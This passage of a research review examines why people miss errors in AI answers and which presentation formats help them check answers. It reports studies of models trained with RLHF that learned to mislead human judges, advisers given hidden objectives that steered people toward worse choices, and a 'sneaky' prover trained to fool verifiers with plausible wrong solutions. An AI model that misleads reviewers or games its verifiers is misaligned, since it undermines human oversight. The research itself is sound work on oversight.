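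The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Zhang and Coston note that the figure was 92% for the measure of productivity. Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The researchers' two registered analyses estimated it at 17 and 23 percentage points, and neither estimate was statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's random preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. With 50 participants, this is suggestive at best. KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their plan after the first 17 people had started.

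When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Anyone who read only their explanations would usually not have learned where the assumptions came from. More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Neither option was wrong, so the 86% does not measure how often reviewers miss errors. An analyst with no strong view may be right to accept a sensible argument. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an account on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Removing the agent to protect analysts' independence might well make their analyses worse.

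The result is discouraging for premise disclosure because the analysts rarely objected even when the agent argued openly for its preferences. An answer that silently relies on a different premise doesn't give reviewers that opportunity to object, and people who adopt a visible assumption this readily are unlikely to look for a hidden one. IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest having agents present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first.

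### Answers that persuade

The agent in that experiment was honest, but a model can also become persuasive in ways that make reviewers miss more errors. Developers commonly train models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge, under time pressure, a model's answers from before and after this training. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a reading passage and about 18 on programming problems.

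Sabour, Liu and colleagues later gave the model a bad aim by instruction instead of by training. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes their experiment, in which 233 people rated four options for a financial or emotional decision before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option best suited the scenario's constraints, but some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse one, such as a product that did not exist. These advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. Preferences shifted toward the worse options by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

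In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called the adviser with the hidden objective helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The figure fell to 79% when the adviser with the hidden objective also used established influence tactics. A service that asked users whether the advice had helped would see some difference, but it would hardly suggest that most of the advice was bad. Because the experiment involved deliberate steering, it is evidence of how far people can be led, but not of how often ordinary models lead them that far.

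### What kind of error was it?

The experiments differ in how many answers were wrong, what the reviewers knew, and whether the error involved a premise.

| Experiment | Share of answers that were wrong | What reviewers knew | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | About 25% | The model is usually right | Factual or reasoning |
| Goulas and colleagues | 100% | A colleague or an AI proposed the grade | Grade conflicts with marks on the page |
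| Beck and colleagues | All or none of the first three, out of ten | An AI suggested the figures | Figure conflicts with a table |
| Liu and colleagues | Planted errors in all three tasks | They should use the chatbot and take the work seriously | Mostly factual; one task involved checking against an article |
| Sabour and colleagues | Two of the three advisers promoted worse options | Nothing about the hidden objective | Advice conflicts with the scenario's constraints |
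| Herdağdelen and colleagues | None | Nothing about the coin flips | Unstated assumption |

A reviewer could catch the wrong grades and emissions figures, like off-premise answers, by comparing the answer with material already on the screen. But nobody in these experiments redefined a term or dropped a condition. The analysts' case did involve a true assumption, but it was designed to be harmless. The experiments therefore don't provide a direct miss rate for errors such as calculating compound interest when the user asked for simple interest.

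In everyday use, reviewers see wrong answers less often than most of these participants did, and may become less watchful as a result. But people who have to live with the consequences probably check more carefully than the teachers, who were volunteers rewarded with a donation of half a euro to charity.

### Expertise helps unevenly

Experts sometimes miss fewer errors than other reviewers. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while working on a company's hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less.

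Other results are less encouraging. IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence in the analyst experiment. In an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas, doctors were apparently no better than lay people at spotting an AI's classification errors, according to the health-technology site DHInsights. The doctors did not notice that a treatment was useless, even though patients recovered just as often without it. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers with assistance.

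One plausible way to reconcile these findings is that expertise helps when experts know what an invalid result looks like and take the time to look for one. It helps much less when the AI's choice is defensible, as both of the analysts' options were. Many unstated assumptions are defensible in this way, including the assumption that interest compounds.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring is one cause. People who see a number or an answer before forming their own view tend to stay close to it. The teachers did so whether the 5 came from a colleague or an AI. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers manipulated the prices on property listings, and experienced estate agents anchored on them as heavily as students did. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features, the neighborhood and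 their professional judgment. The analysts similarly gave reasons for their choices without mentioning Claude Code. Asking reviewers whether an AI has influenced them is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

Reviewers also check less carefully when they expect few errors. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment. The same reviewer can therefore accept a confident error and overrule a correct answer, so too much trust in AI is only part of the problem.

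Telling people that errors occur makes some difference. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who were not warned. Both groups estimated the error rate at between 20% and 25%, with no significant difference. But a reviewer who knows roughly how often the AI is wrong still has to work out which answers are wrong.

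Checking also takes time and may bring the checker little benefit. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, just having to enter the right figure made people accept more wrong ones. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that double-checking can use up the time the tool saved. It also cites research on service workers, who didn't check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

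Checking takes the most effort with agents, which may produce more code than anyone can comfortably read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents daily, about what they look at (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result afterward. Because agent-written code is hard to review, some of them treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this oversight as efficient, not perfect. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews of this kind can't show how many errors the developers missed.

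Passing tests are weak evidence that an agent understood the request. Suppose an agent reads "simple interest" as compound interest and writes both the program and its test. The program returns 1,576.25, which matches the test's expected value, so the test passes. Only someone who compares the test with the request will see that both the program and the test are wrong. If the developer and the agent agree on a plan first, the developer has a better chance of catching a misreading while it is still easy to correct.

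The remaining cause is that people don't go back to the request. Liu and colleagues found that participants with low overreliance tended to read the task carefully at the start, while those with high overreliance skipped this step. This is only a correlation, because careful people may differ in other ways too. Skipping the request is especially risky with off-premise answers, because rechecking the arithmetic cannot reveal the error.

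In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the task. Users who have just typed their own request know what they meant, so they might notice immediately if an answer departs from it, but they might also feel no need to reread the request.

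## Which ways of presenting an answer make it easier to check?

Premise disclosure gives the reviewer more to read, which does not always help. Researchers have tested several other ways of presenting answers, including explanations, links to sources, diagrams and step-by-step displays. Some help people reject wrong answers, while others mostly make every answer more convincing. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about premise disclosure, because none of them compared off-premise answers with and without it.

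### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictional model called Theta. They did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

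| What Theta showed | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Minutes spent when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't help them tell which answers to doubt. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well Theta's explanations justified its answers at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but added about half a minute per wrong answer. When Theta gave both links and an explanation, acceptance of wrong answers rose most of the way back.

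In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions on which people in a pilot did worse than guessing, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

People were 4.8 percentage points less accurate with links than with explanations when Theta was right, but 14.6 points more accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancel out when about 25% of the answers are wrong (4.8 / (4.8 + 14.6)). If fewer answers are wrong, people would make more correct decisions overall with explanations, but they would still miss more of the errors than with links.

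Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Those who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the linked pages were generally accurate and relevant.

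In a smaller study before the main experiment, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT handled the doubling correctly but added a wrong assumption about the size of the board. One participant accepted its answer at first and noticed the mistake only after checking the sources.

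Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, more directly compared giving people source material with giving them explanations. Participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had a model's explanation of the answer.

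Both the paragraphs and the model's explanations saved people time compared with the full article. People with the paragraphs judged the details about as well as those with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more wrong details, even though the model, told to justify each answer, sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead.

The search that retrieved the paragraphs used the AI's answer as part of its query, so a wrong answer influenced which evidence the reviewer saw. An excerpt could also leave out the same condition that the answer dropped, and the reviewer then couldn't use it to catch the error. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may be better for complicated answers, and they cite earlier work in which people using retrieved passages missed more of the relevant information.

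### Contradictions and length

Reviewers can sometimes catch an error without an outside source because the answer contradicts itself. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. But 70% is a high miss rate for errors that most readers could find by comparing two sentences.

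In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of a response affects whether people catch its errors. Twenty-four people, mostly professionals, judged 15 GPT-5 responses to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had made seven of the responses wrong by changing the conclusion but leaving the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed that the two didn't match. The researchers estimate that participants caught 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

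This experiment is too small to establish an ideal length for answers. The ranges of uncertainty overlap (13–42%, 36–71% and 17–49%). Friedman and colleagues also sorted the responses by length instead of writing the same response at three lengths. With only seven wrong responses, each length group had two or three on average, and the medium ones may just have contained errors that were easier to spot. The longest response had 150 words, so the result can't be applied to the several pages that a model might write about a contract.

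### Steps, graphs and labeled premises

A designer can rearrange the model's reasoning instead of adding material. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 students solutions to school math problems in one of four formats. One was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and presented the reasoning as separate steps, lines of simplified code, or a diagram of connected nodes. These also kept the problem and a summary of its key facts in a panel beside the reasoning, with matching colors for each quantity.

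| Format | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column is weak evidence because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups, so a format that merely made students suspicious would have looked like an improvement. The second column is more convincing, since students can't find the wrong step through suspicion alone. No difference in time between any two formats was statistically significant. The paper also reports exactly the same overall test result for all three outcomes, which is very unlikely to be right, though its separate comparisons between formats differ.

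Zhou and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which changes helped. Students rated the side panel and the summary as useful, but such ratings can be misleading.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes the format that came closest to premise disclosure. The model first listed the facts and the question from the user's problem, then labeled the goal, premises and result of each step. Readers could click on a premise to see where it came from. In an online experiment, 80 people each checked solutions to four math problems, in either this format or ordinary step-by-step text. Two of the four solutions were wrong.

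People rated the structured format as easier to use and more useful than ordinary text. But they correctly judged 62% of the solutions with it and 68% with ordinary text, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 13 of the 37 people who used the structured format recognized at least one of the two mistakes, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary text. The model wrote separate solutions for each format, so the mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. The structured responses were also about three times as long, including their hidden markup. Schröppel suggests the extra length may have canceled out the benefit of the structure.

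Graphs can help or hurt, depending on the task. In *Graphionale* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues had 204 people solve either word puzzles, with clues such as what someone was doing at each hour of the day, or picture puzzles, which asked for the missing image in a pattern. Participants gave an initial answer, read a model's reasoning as text or as a graph of supporting and opposing arguments, and could then change their answer. The text and the graph contained the same information, and the reasoning supported a wrong answer in five of the 15 puzzles.

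On word puzzles, the graph reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed by 14 percentage points overall. The reduction was 20 points on hard puzzles, and there was no difference on easy ones. On picture puzzles, the graph made people 19 points more likely to reject right answers and 23 points less likely to replace the model's wrong answer with the correct one.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the graph and the task. Readers can compare each node with a written clue in a word puzzle, but in a picture puzzle they have to translate an abstract statement back into shapes and positions. Several participants asked for highlights on the images. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment did not test a version with highlights.

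Some of the wrong reasoning in these puzzles also had missing or false premises. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues examined 60 graphs supporting wrong answers. Seventeen percent left out an essential constraint, and 43% contained invented or incorrect evidence, most commonly in the picture puzzles. They selected examples of wrong reasoning for the experiment to reflect this mix, but did not report whether people caught these errors more or less often than faulty inferences.

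People preferred the worse format for both kinds of puzzle. The graph helped with word puzzles, but people were less satisfied with it there. They were more satisfied with it for picture puzzles, where it hurt. Together with Schröppel's result, this is a good reason not to choose a format for showing premises by asking users which they like.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A model can also be trained to write solutions that are easier to check, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They did this because ordinary training, which rewarded a model only for getting school math problems right, made its solutions longer and eventually almost unreadable, even when the answers were correct. According to OpenAI's summary of this work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024),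 people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily optimized model.

The method is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it tries to write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round works as follows:

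1. The prover writes solutions to problems with known answers, some of them right and some wrong.
2. The verifier learns to give the right solutions higher scores than the wrong ones.
3. The prover practices both roles and learns from the rewards it receives.
4. The new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, become part of the next verifier's training material.

Both models start each round from their original state, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. A trick that fooled one verifier is less likely to fool the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a subtler one.

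The reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with the prover's other attempts at the same problem. Let V′ be the verifier's score for the solution minus the average score for those attempts:

reward = a × V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise

Here a is +1 if the solution suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −1 otherwise. A correct solution from the helpful prover still gets −1 if it is less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness before convincingness, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, and the researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognize the styles instead of looking for errors.

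Ideally, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions, a property called completeness. The verifier also rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write, which is called soundness. Real models only approximate these properties. Training produced poor solutions when the verifier was much smaller than a thousandth of the prover's size, or as large as the prover.

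Kirchner and colleagues tested the solutions on 75 paid judges, who had 45 seconds per solution and no paper or calculator, and who made almost 16,000 judgments in total. Over the rounds, the judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written math. The training therefore kept solutions about as legible as the original model's, but no more legible, while the model got better at math.

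The judges' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, which fits with the prover's errors becoming subtler. But this result comes from a pilot with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month and had a minute per solution. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, because practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

The model trained for legibility also gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for correctness, a shortfall known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of 60% against 80% on school math problems.

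In samples that OpenAI published, training changed how the model presented its answers. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the model has to find the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. The original model started calculating at once, while the trained model repeated each fact before using it. Nobody had prescribed this format, so the model may have learned that restating facts helps to convince the verifier.

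The sneaky prover also learned to write restatements. In one sample, it correctly repeats that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, then multiplies Aliya's age by five. These are only a few samples, but they show that a model can produce the falsely reassuring restatements described earlier.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the legibility tax was avoidable, because their model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated these tasks by having a solver work out the answer and a translator rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, so the tax almost disappeared. A single model that they trained in roughly the older way scored 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that it had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain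 some of the gap.

They used small, old models, including Llama 2 from 2023, and did not test the translated solutions on people, so it is still unknown whether human reviewers would find them easier to check. They also call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, whether or not it keeps the solver's reasoning. If the solver had compounded the interest in a question about simple interest, the translator could keep the figure of 1,576.25 and either show the compounding or invent different steps that lead to it. The training does discourage convincing translations of wrong answers, but only on problems with known answers.

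Both methods are limited by their reliance on known answers. In a school math problem, the correct answer follows from the stated facts, so an answer that ignores one of them will usually be wrong, and the verifier can learn to reject it. But many everyday requests, such as summarizing a contract or analyzing a company's data, have no answer key.

### What the reviewer can compare the answer with

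The material presented with an answer can persuade reviewers without being checkable. To be checkable, it must include something they can compare with a source the model didn't write, so that an error can show up as a mismatch. Most of the results above fit this distinction.

| Format | What the reviewer could compare | Result for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | The answer with the model's own reasons | More accepted |
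| Links (Kim and colleagues) | The answer with outside pages | Fewer accepted |
| Explanation (Irons and colleagues) | The answer with a model's account of the article | More accepted |
| Paragraphs (Irons and colleagues) | The answer with the article's own words | About as many caught as with the full article |
| Interactive steps (Zhou and colleagues) | Each step with the problem beside it | Faulty step found more often |
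| Graph for word puzzles (Wang and colleagues) | Each node with a written clue | Fewer accepted |
| Graph for picture puzzles (Wang and colleagues) | Abstract statements with images | Fewer corrected |
| Labeled premises (Schröppel) | Each premise with the problem, in a much longer text | No significant difference |

But an independent source is not enough. Zhou and colleagues' students could also see the problem in the ordinary text version, as could the people who read Wang and colleagues' textual reasoning, so the better formats seem to have helped by making the comparison easier. Schröppel's format probably made each comparison easier but required many more. The unopened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment show that many people will skip a comparison if it takes even one click.

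The source also has to be relevant to the error. Suppose a model explains its answer to the simple-interest question by showing the balance after each year as 10,500, 11,025 and 11,576.25. The explanation is short and clear, and every number is right for compound interest. A link to a bank's page about compound interest would confirm the method, so a reviewer who followed it might become more confident in the wrong answer. To catch the error, the reviewer would need to check the user's request, which is the only place the word "simple" appears.

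For off-premise answers, then, the independent source is the request. It has some advantages over the sources in these experiments, because it is usually on the same screen and the model can misquote it but can't change it. A paid rater or a manager approving someone else's work doesn't have the user's memory of the request, so they would probably benefit more than the user from seeing it beside the answer, as in the interface by Zhou and colleagues.

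Comparing an answer with the request is most useful when the model has contradicted or redefined something. If the model has dropped a condition, the reviewer has to notice that something is missing, which is harder, especially if the model chose which parts of the request to repeat. If the model has added an assumption, the request may contain nothing to compare it with. The question about the Go board didn't mention the board's size, so the participant had to find it elsewhere.

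## Does repeating the user's facts back help people catch errors?

Repeating the user's facts back probably helps people catch answers that rest on a misreading. But most of the evidence comes from related tasks, and none of the experiments below compares reviewers' miss rates with and without a restatement. A restatement also doesn't help when the model repeats a fact correctly and then ignores it.

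### From a search to a comparison

A reviewer who reads only "The interest is 1,576.25" has to look for a possible error in the rate, the period, the method and the arithmetic. If the answer also restates the user's facts, the reviewer can compare them with the request. The request contains four facts (10,000, 5%, simple interest and three years), so checking the restatement takes four comparisons and no calculation.

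Reviewers have to compare the restatement with the request in both directions. Checking each item in the restatement against the request will reveal contradictions and additions. To find a dropped condition, the reviewer has to check that each fact in the request appears in the restatement, which someone who reads the answer first may never do.

### Readback

Pilots and air traffic controllers have long relied on repeating information back to catch errors. The controller gives an altitude, the pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for a difference. Hospital staff do the same with test results they receive by telephone. A listener can miss an error in the readback, much as a reviewer can miss one in a restatement. A correct readback can also be followed by an error, as when a pilot reads back the right altitude and then sets the wrong one.

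*Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* reports a survey of 92 doctors, residents and nurses at a public hospital. They typically gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 to the statement that readbacks significantly reduce communication errors and improve patient safety. They also saw obstacles, including a lack of time and difficulty deciding which communications need a readback. Deciding which assumptions a model should disclose is a similar problem. But a survey of opinions can't show how many errors readbacks catch.

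### Confirmation in spoken dialogue

Early speech recognition was so poor that designers of telephone systems had to decide how to confirm what a caller had said. Danieli and Gerbino describe two 1993 trials of an Italian train timetable service in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*. The system correctly understood only 51% of callers' sentences in the first trial and 59% in the second.

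One version of the service used explicit confirmation. When a caller asked to go from Turin to Milan and the system heard "Trento", it asked whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milan, yes or no. The other version used implicit confirmation, which puts the restatement inside the next question. When a caller asked to go from Milan to Rome and the system heard "Merano", it asked what time the caller wanted to leave Merano. To correct the error, the caller had to notice the wrong city and object instead of answering the question.

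Each caller tried both versions. The first trial had 20 callers who were new to such services, and the second had 15 members of the laboratory's staff.

| Callers and version | Calls that succeeded | Turns per call | Time per call | Turns spent on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users, explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s | 10.0% |
| New users, implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s | 27.0% |
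| Staff, explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s | 9.5% |
| Staff, implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s | 15.0% |

In Danieli and Gerbino's study, calls succeeded more often with explicit confirmation but took nearly twice as many turns. The implicit version may have failed more often because the system misheard corrections, and not because callers overlooked more errors. The caller who wanted Milan had to reject Merano and repeat the right city, and added a departure time in the same sentence, which is harder for a computer to recognize than "no". The study did not report how often callers let a wrong city pass. Some of the extra turns came from other features of the explicit version, which could ask callers to spell a word or say it in isolation and gave more information about train services.

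The implicit version treated anything the caller didn't object to as confirmed. For example, after the caller corrected Merano to Milan, it accepted Rome without requesting confirmation. This is the accommodation Lewis described, and it works only if the caller is listening for errors.

A restatement at the top of a finished AI answer works more like implicit confirmation, since the reader can read on without responding. A model could instead restate the request and wait for a "yes" before starting. That would be tedious for a question about interest but might be worthwhile for an agent about to spend an hour writing code. Even then, people may get used to pressing "yes" without reading.

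### Database queries in plain language

More recent studies have tested restatements of computer code. A model can translate a question from English into SQL, a language for querying databases, but a user who can't read SQL can check the translation only by looking at the result.

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that turns the query back into numbered steps in English. In the paper's worked example, a user wants data from the first quarter of 2022. One step reads "Keep the records where month is January", and no step mentions the year. The user changes January to "between January and March" and adds a step for 2022. The query therefore had two errors, but only the wrong month appeared in the steps. To notice the missing year, the user had to remember asking for a particular one.

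Thirty people tried this tool and two older ones on a set of database questions, with eight questions and ten minutes for each tool. Half of them had never used SQL. The same model wrote the queries for all three tools, and roughly half of its first attempts were wrong.

| Tool | How it showed the query | How people could correct it | Finished tasks with a wrong query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | No step-by-step restatement | Multiple-choice questions | 44% |
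| DIY | Steps in English | Drop-down menus | 33% |
| SQLucid | Steps in English, linked to the data | Rewriting any step | 15% |

The last column is this study's closest measure to a miss rate. According to Tian and colleagues, participants believed the query was right in the cases it counts. The column gives these cases as a share of all finished tasks, not of wrong first attempts, and leaves out questions that people skipped or didn't reach.

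The drop from 44% to 15% is hard to credit to the restatement, because DIY restated the query too. SQLucid also let people rewrite the steps, highlighted the matching data and showed the result of each step. In a second study, eight people used SQLucid with and without the highlighting and step results. Accuracy was 81.6% without these two features and 84.3% with them, while the number of finished tasks rose from 4.9 to 6.4 out of eight. The features seem to have improved speed more than accuracy. Much of SQLucid's advantage over DIY may therefore come from letting people rewrite steps, though different people took part in the two studies. Every version included the restatement, so its own contribution is unknown.

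The restatement did make the task accessible to people who couldn't have read the query. With SQLucid, participants who had never used SQL answered an average of 5.4 questions correctly, compared with 5.9 for experts. The differences between levels of expertise were not statistically significant, but with only five experts, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

People were also more confident with SQLucid, at 6.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.3 for DIY and 3.8 for MISP. The tools rank in the same order on accuracy, which is encouraging. But DIY's rating is fairly high, given that people got a third of the tasks they finished with it wrong.

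### Finding an error and repairing it

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) did include a condition without restatement. Its 26 participants had 45 minutes to fix as many incorrect model-written queries as they could. For each query, they could either edit the SQL directly or use one of three aids: step-by-step explanations in the style of DIY, a diagram of the query, or a chatbot.

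People fixed 56% of the queries with the explanations, 60% with the diagram, 53% with the chatbot, and 55% without any aid. Neither these rates nor the average times for successful repairs differed significantly.

This result may understate the value of the explanations. If someone ignored an aid and edited the query directly, Ning and colleagues counted that task as unaided. Experts did this for about half of the tasks that came with explanations, compared with 14% for novices. This added more expert work to the unaided group, and experts may have been better at fixing queries anyway.

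In a questionnaire, most participants rated the explanations as useful for identifying the wrong part of a query, but half said they were not useful for repairing it. The drop-down menus let people replace a term but not add a missing clause. The paper's conclusion that explanations help people find errors more than repair them is based on the questionnaire ratings. It is plausible, but ratings may not show what helps people. In the experiments by Schröppel and by Wang and colleagues, people preferred formats that didn't help them. Every query was also wrong, so participants never had to decide whether to accept one. Reviewers of AI answers often need only to reject an answer or send it back, so an aid that helps them find errors could be valuable even if it doesn't help them make repairs.

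### Spreadsheet code in plain language

Spreadsheet users can have the same problem with generated code. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built an Excel tool that translated a user's request into Python code, ran it and showed the result but not the code. For half of the 24 participants, the tool also translated the code back into numbered English steps that they could edit. The others got general advice on how to phrase requests.

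One task was to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The table had columns for both the host city and the winner, and the model sometimes wrote code that counted the games played in New Orleans instead. This error was hard to spot from the number alone. But the first step in the restatement was to select the rows where the host city is New Orleans, and one participant said they immediately saw that the model had picked the wrong column.

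In another task, participants had to identify houses that had a basement, had been renovated and were built in 1970 or later. The model often applied only one or two of these three conditions. Participants who saw the restatement were more likely to recognize a partial answer and build on it, while the others more often discarded it and rephrased the request. So a restatement can reveal dropped conditions, at least when there are only three and the user has them in mind.

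Everyone in both groups eventually solved every task, so the experiment can't show whether the restatement reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. People with the restatement took about 33 minutes and the others about 28, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence that restatements helped comes from what participants said while working and how they changed their requests. It shows how a restatement can expose an error, but not how often it does.

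Participants also said the steps made them trust the results more, and one imagined relying on the tool "more and more". Such trust is reasonable if people keep reading the steps. But if they trust the tool because it always shows its steps, and then stop reading them, the restatement will reassure them without helping them catch errors.

### Writing out the facts before the reasoning

The tools described so far produced the restatement after the query or code. A model can also write out the facts first and then reason from them, which might make it less likely to depart from them. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to do this on math problems. The models restate the task, list the given facts and make a plan before solving the problem, then rate their confidence in the answer.

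In the final stage of training, each solution received a reward with four equally weighted parts:

reward = ¼ (correct answer + required sections + references + calibrated confidence)

The reference part gave a third of its credit for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that the reasoning mentioned. A model could earn credit by writing "from the facts" without using the facts. To check for this, Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus, judge whether each reference matched the reasoning around it. It judged that 92–98% did.

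Crowd workers rated whether the reasoning kept to the listed facts in solutions to 20 problems from each of four test sets. They judged that it did in 86–93% of cases, while the AI judges put this at 97% or more for the same model. The crowd workers' ratings may have been lower partly because they struggled with advanced math. But if their ratings are roughly right, the reasoning departed from the listed facts in about one solution in ten. The ratings don't measure whether the listed facts matched the problem, so a reviewer would need to check that separately.

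In another experiment, Sun and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depended on the facts it had written down. They took problems the model had solved correctly, multiplied every number in its restatement, fact list and plan by a random factor between two and five, and had it continue from the altered text. Accuracy fell by 27–50 percentage points for the smallest model but only 4–19 points for the largest. The larger models often detected the mismatch and used the numbers from the original problem.

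Sun and colleagues reasonably conclude that the written facts influence the answer, but their results are less comforting for a reviewer. On school math problems, the largest model still gave the right answer about 90% of the time when the numbers in its restatement were wrong. If a capable model can disregard a wrong restatement and answer correctly, it could presumably also disregard a correct one and answer wrongly, though the experiment didn't test this. The leading commercial models are far more capable than models of this size and may depend even less on what they have written.

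The format did make the models' responses disclose one kind of influence more often. When a note added to the problem gave a professor's answer and changed the model's answer from wrong to right, the largest model's responses acknowledged the note in 86–97% of cases, compared with 66–89% for a model with similar training but no required sections.

On three sets of competition problems, the largest model's accuracy was 3.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower than the comparison model's, although the difference on easier math was negligible. Writing the sections didn't make the output longer overall, because the two larger models generally wrote shorter reasoning than their counterparts.

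### Restating only the facts that are needed

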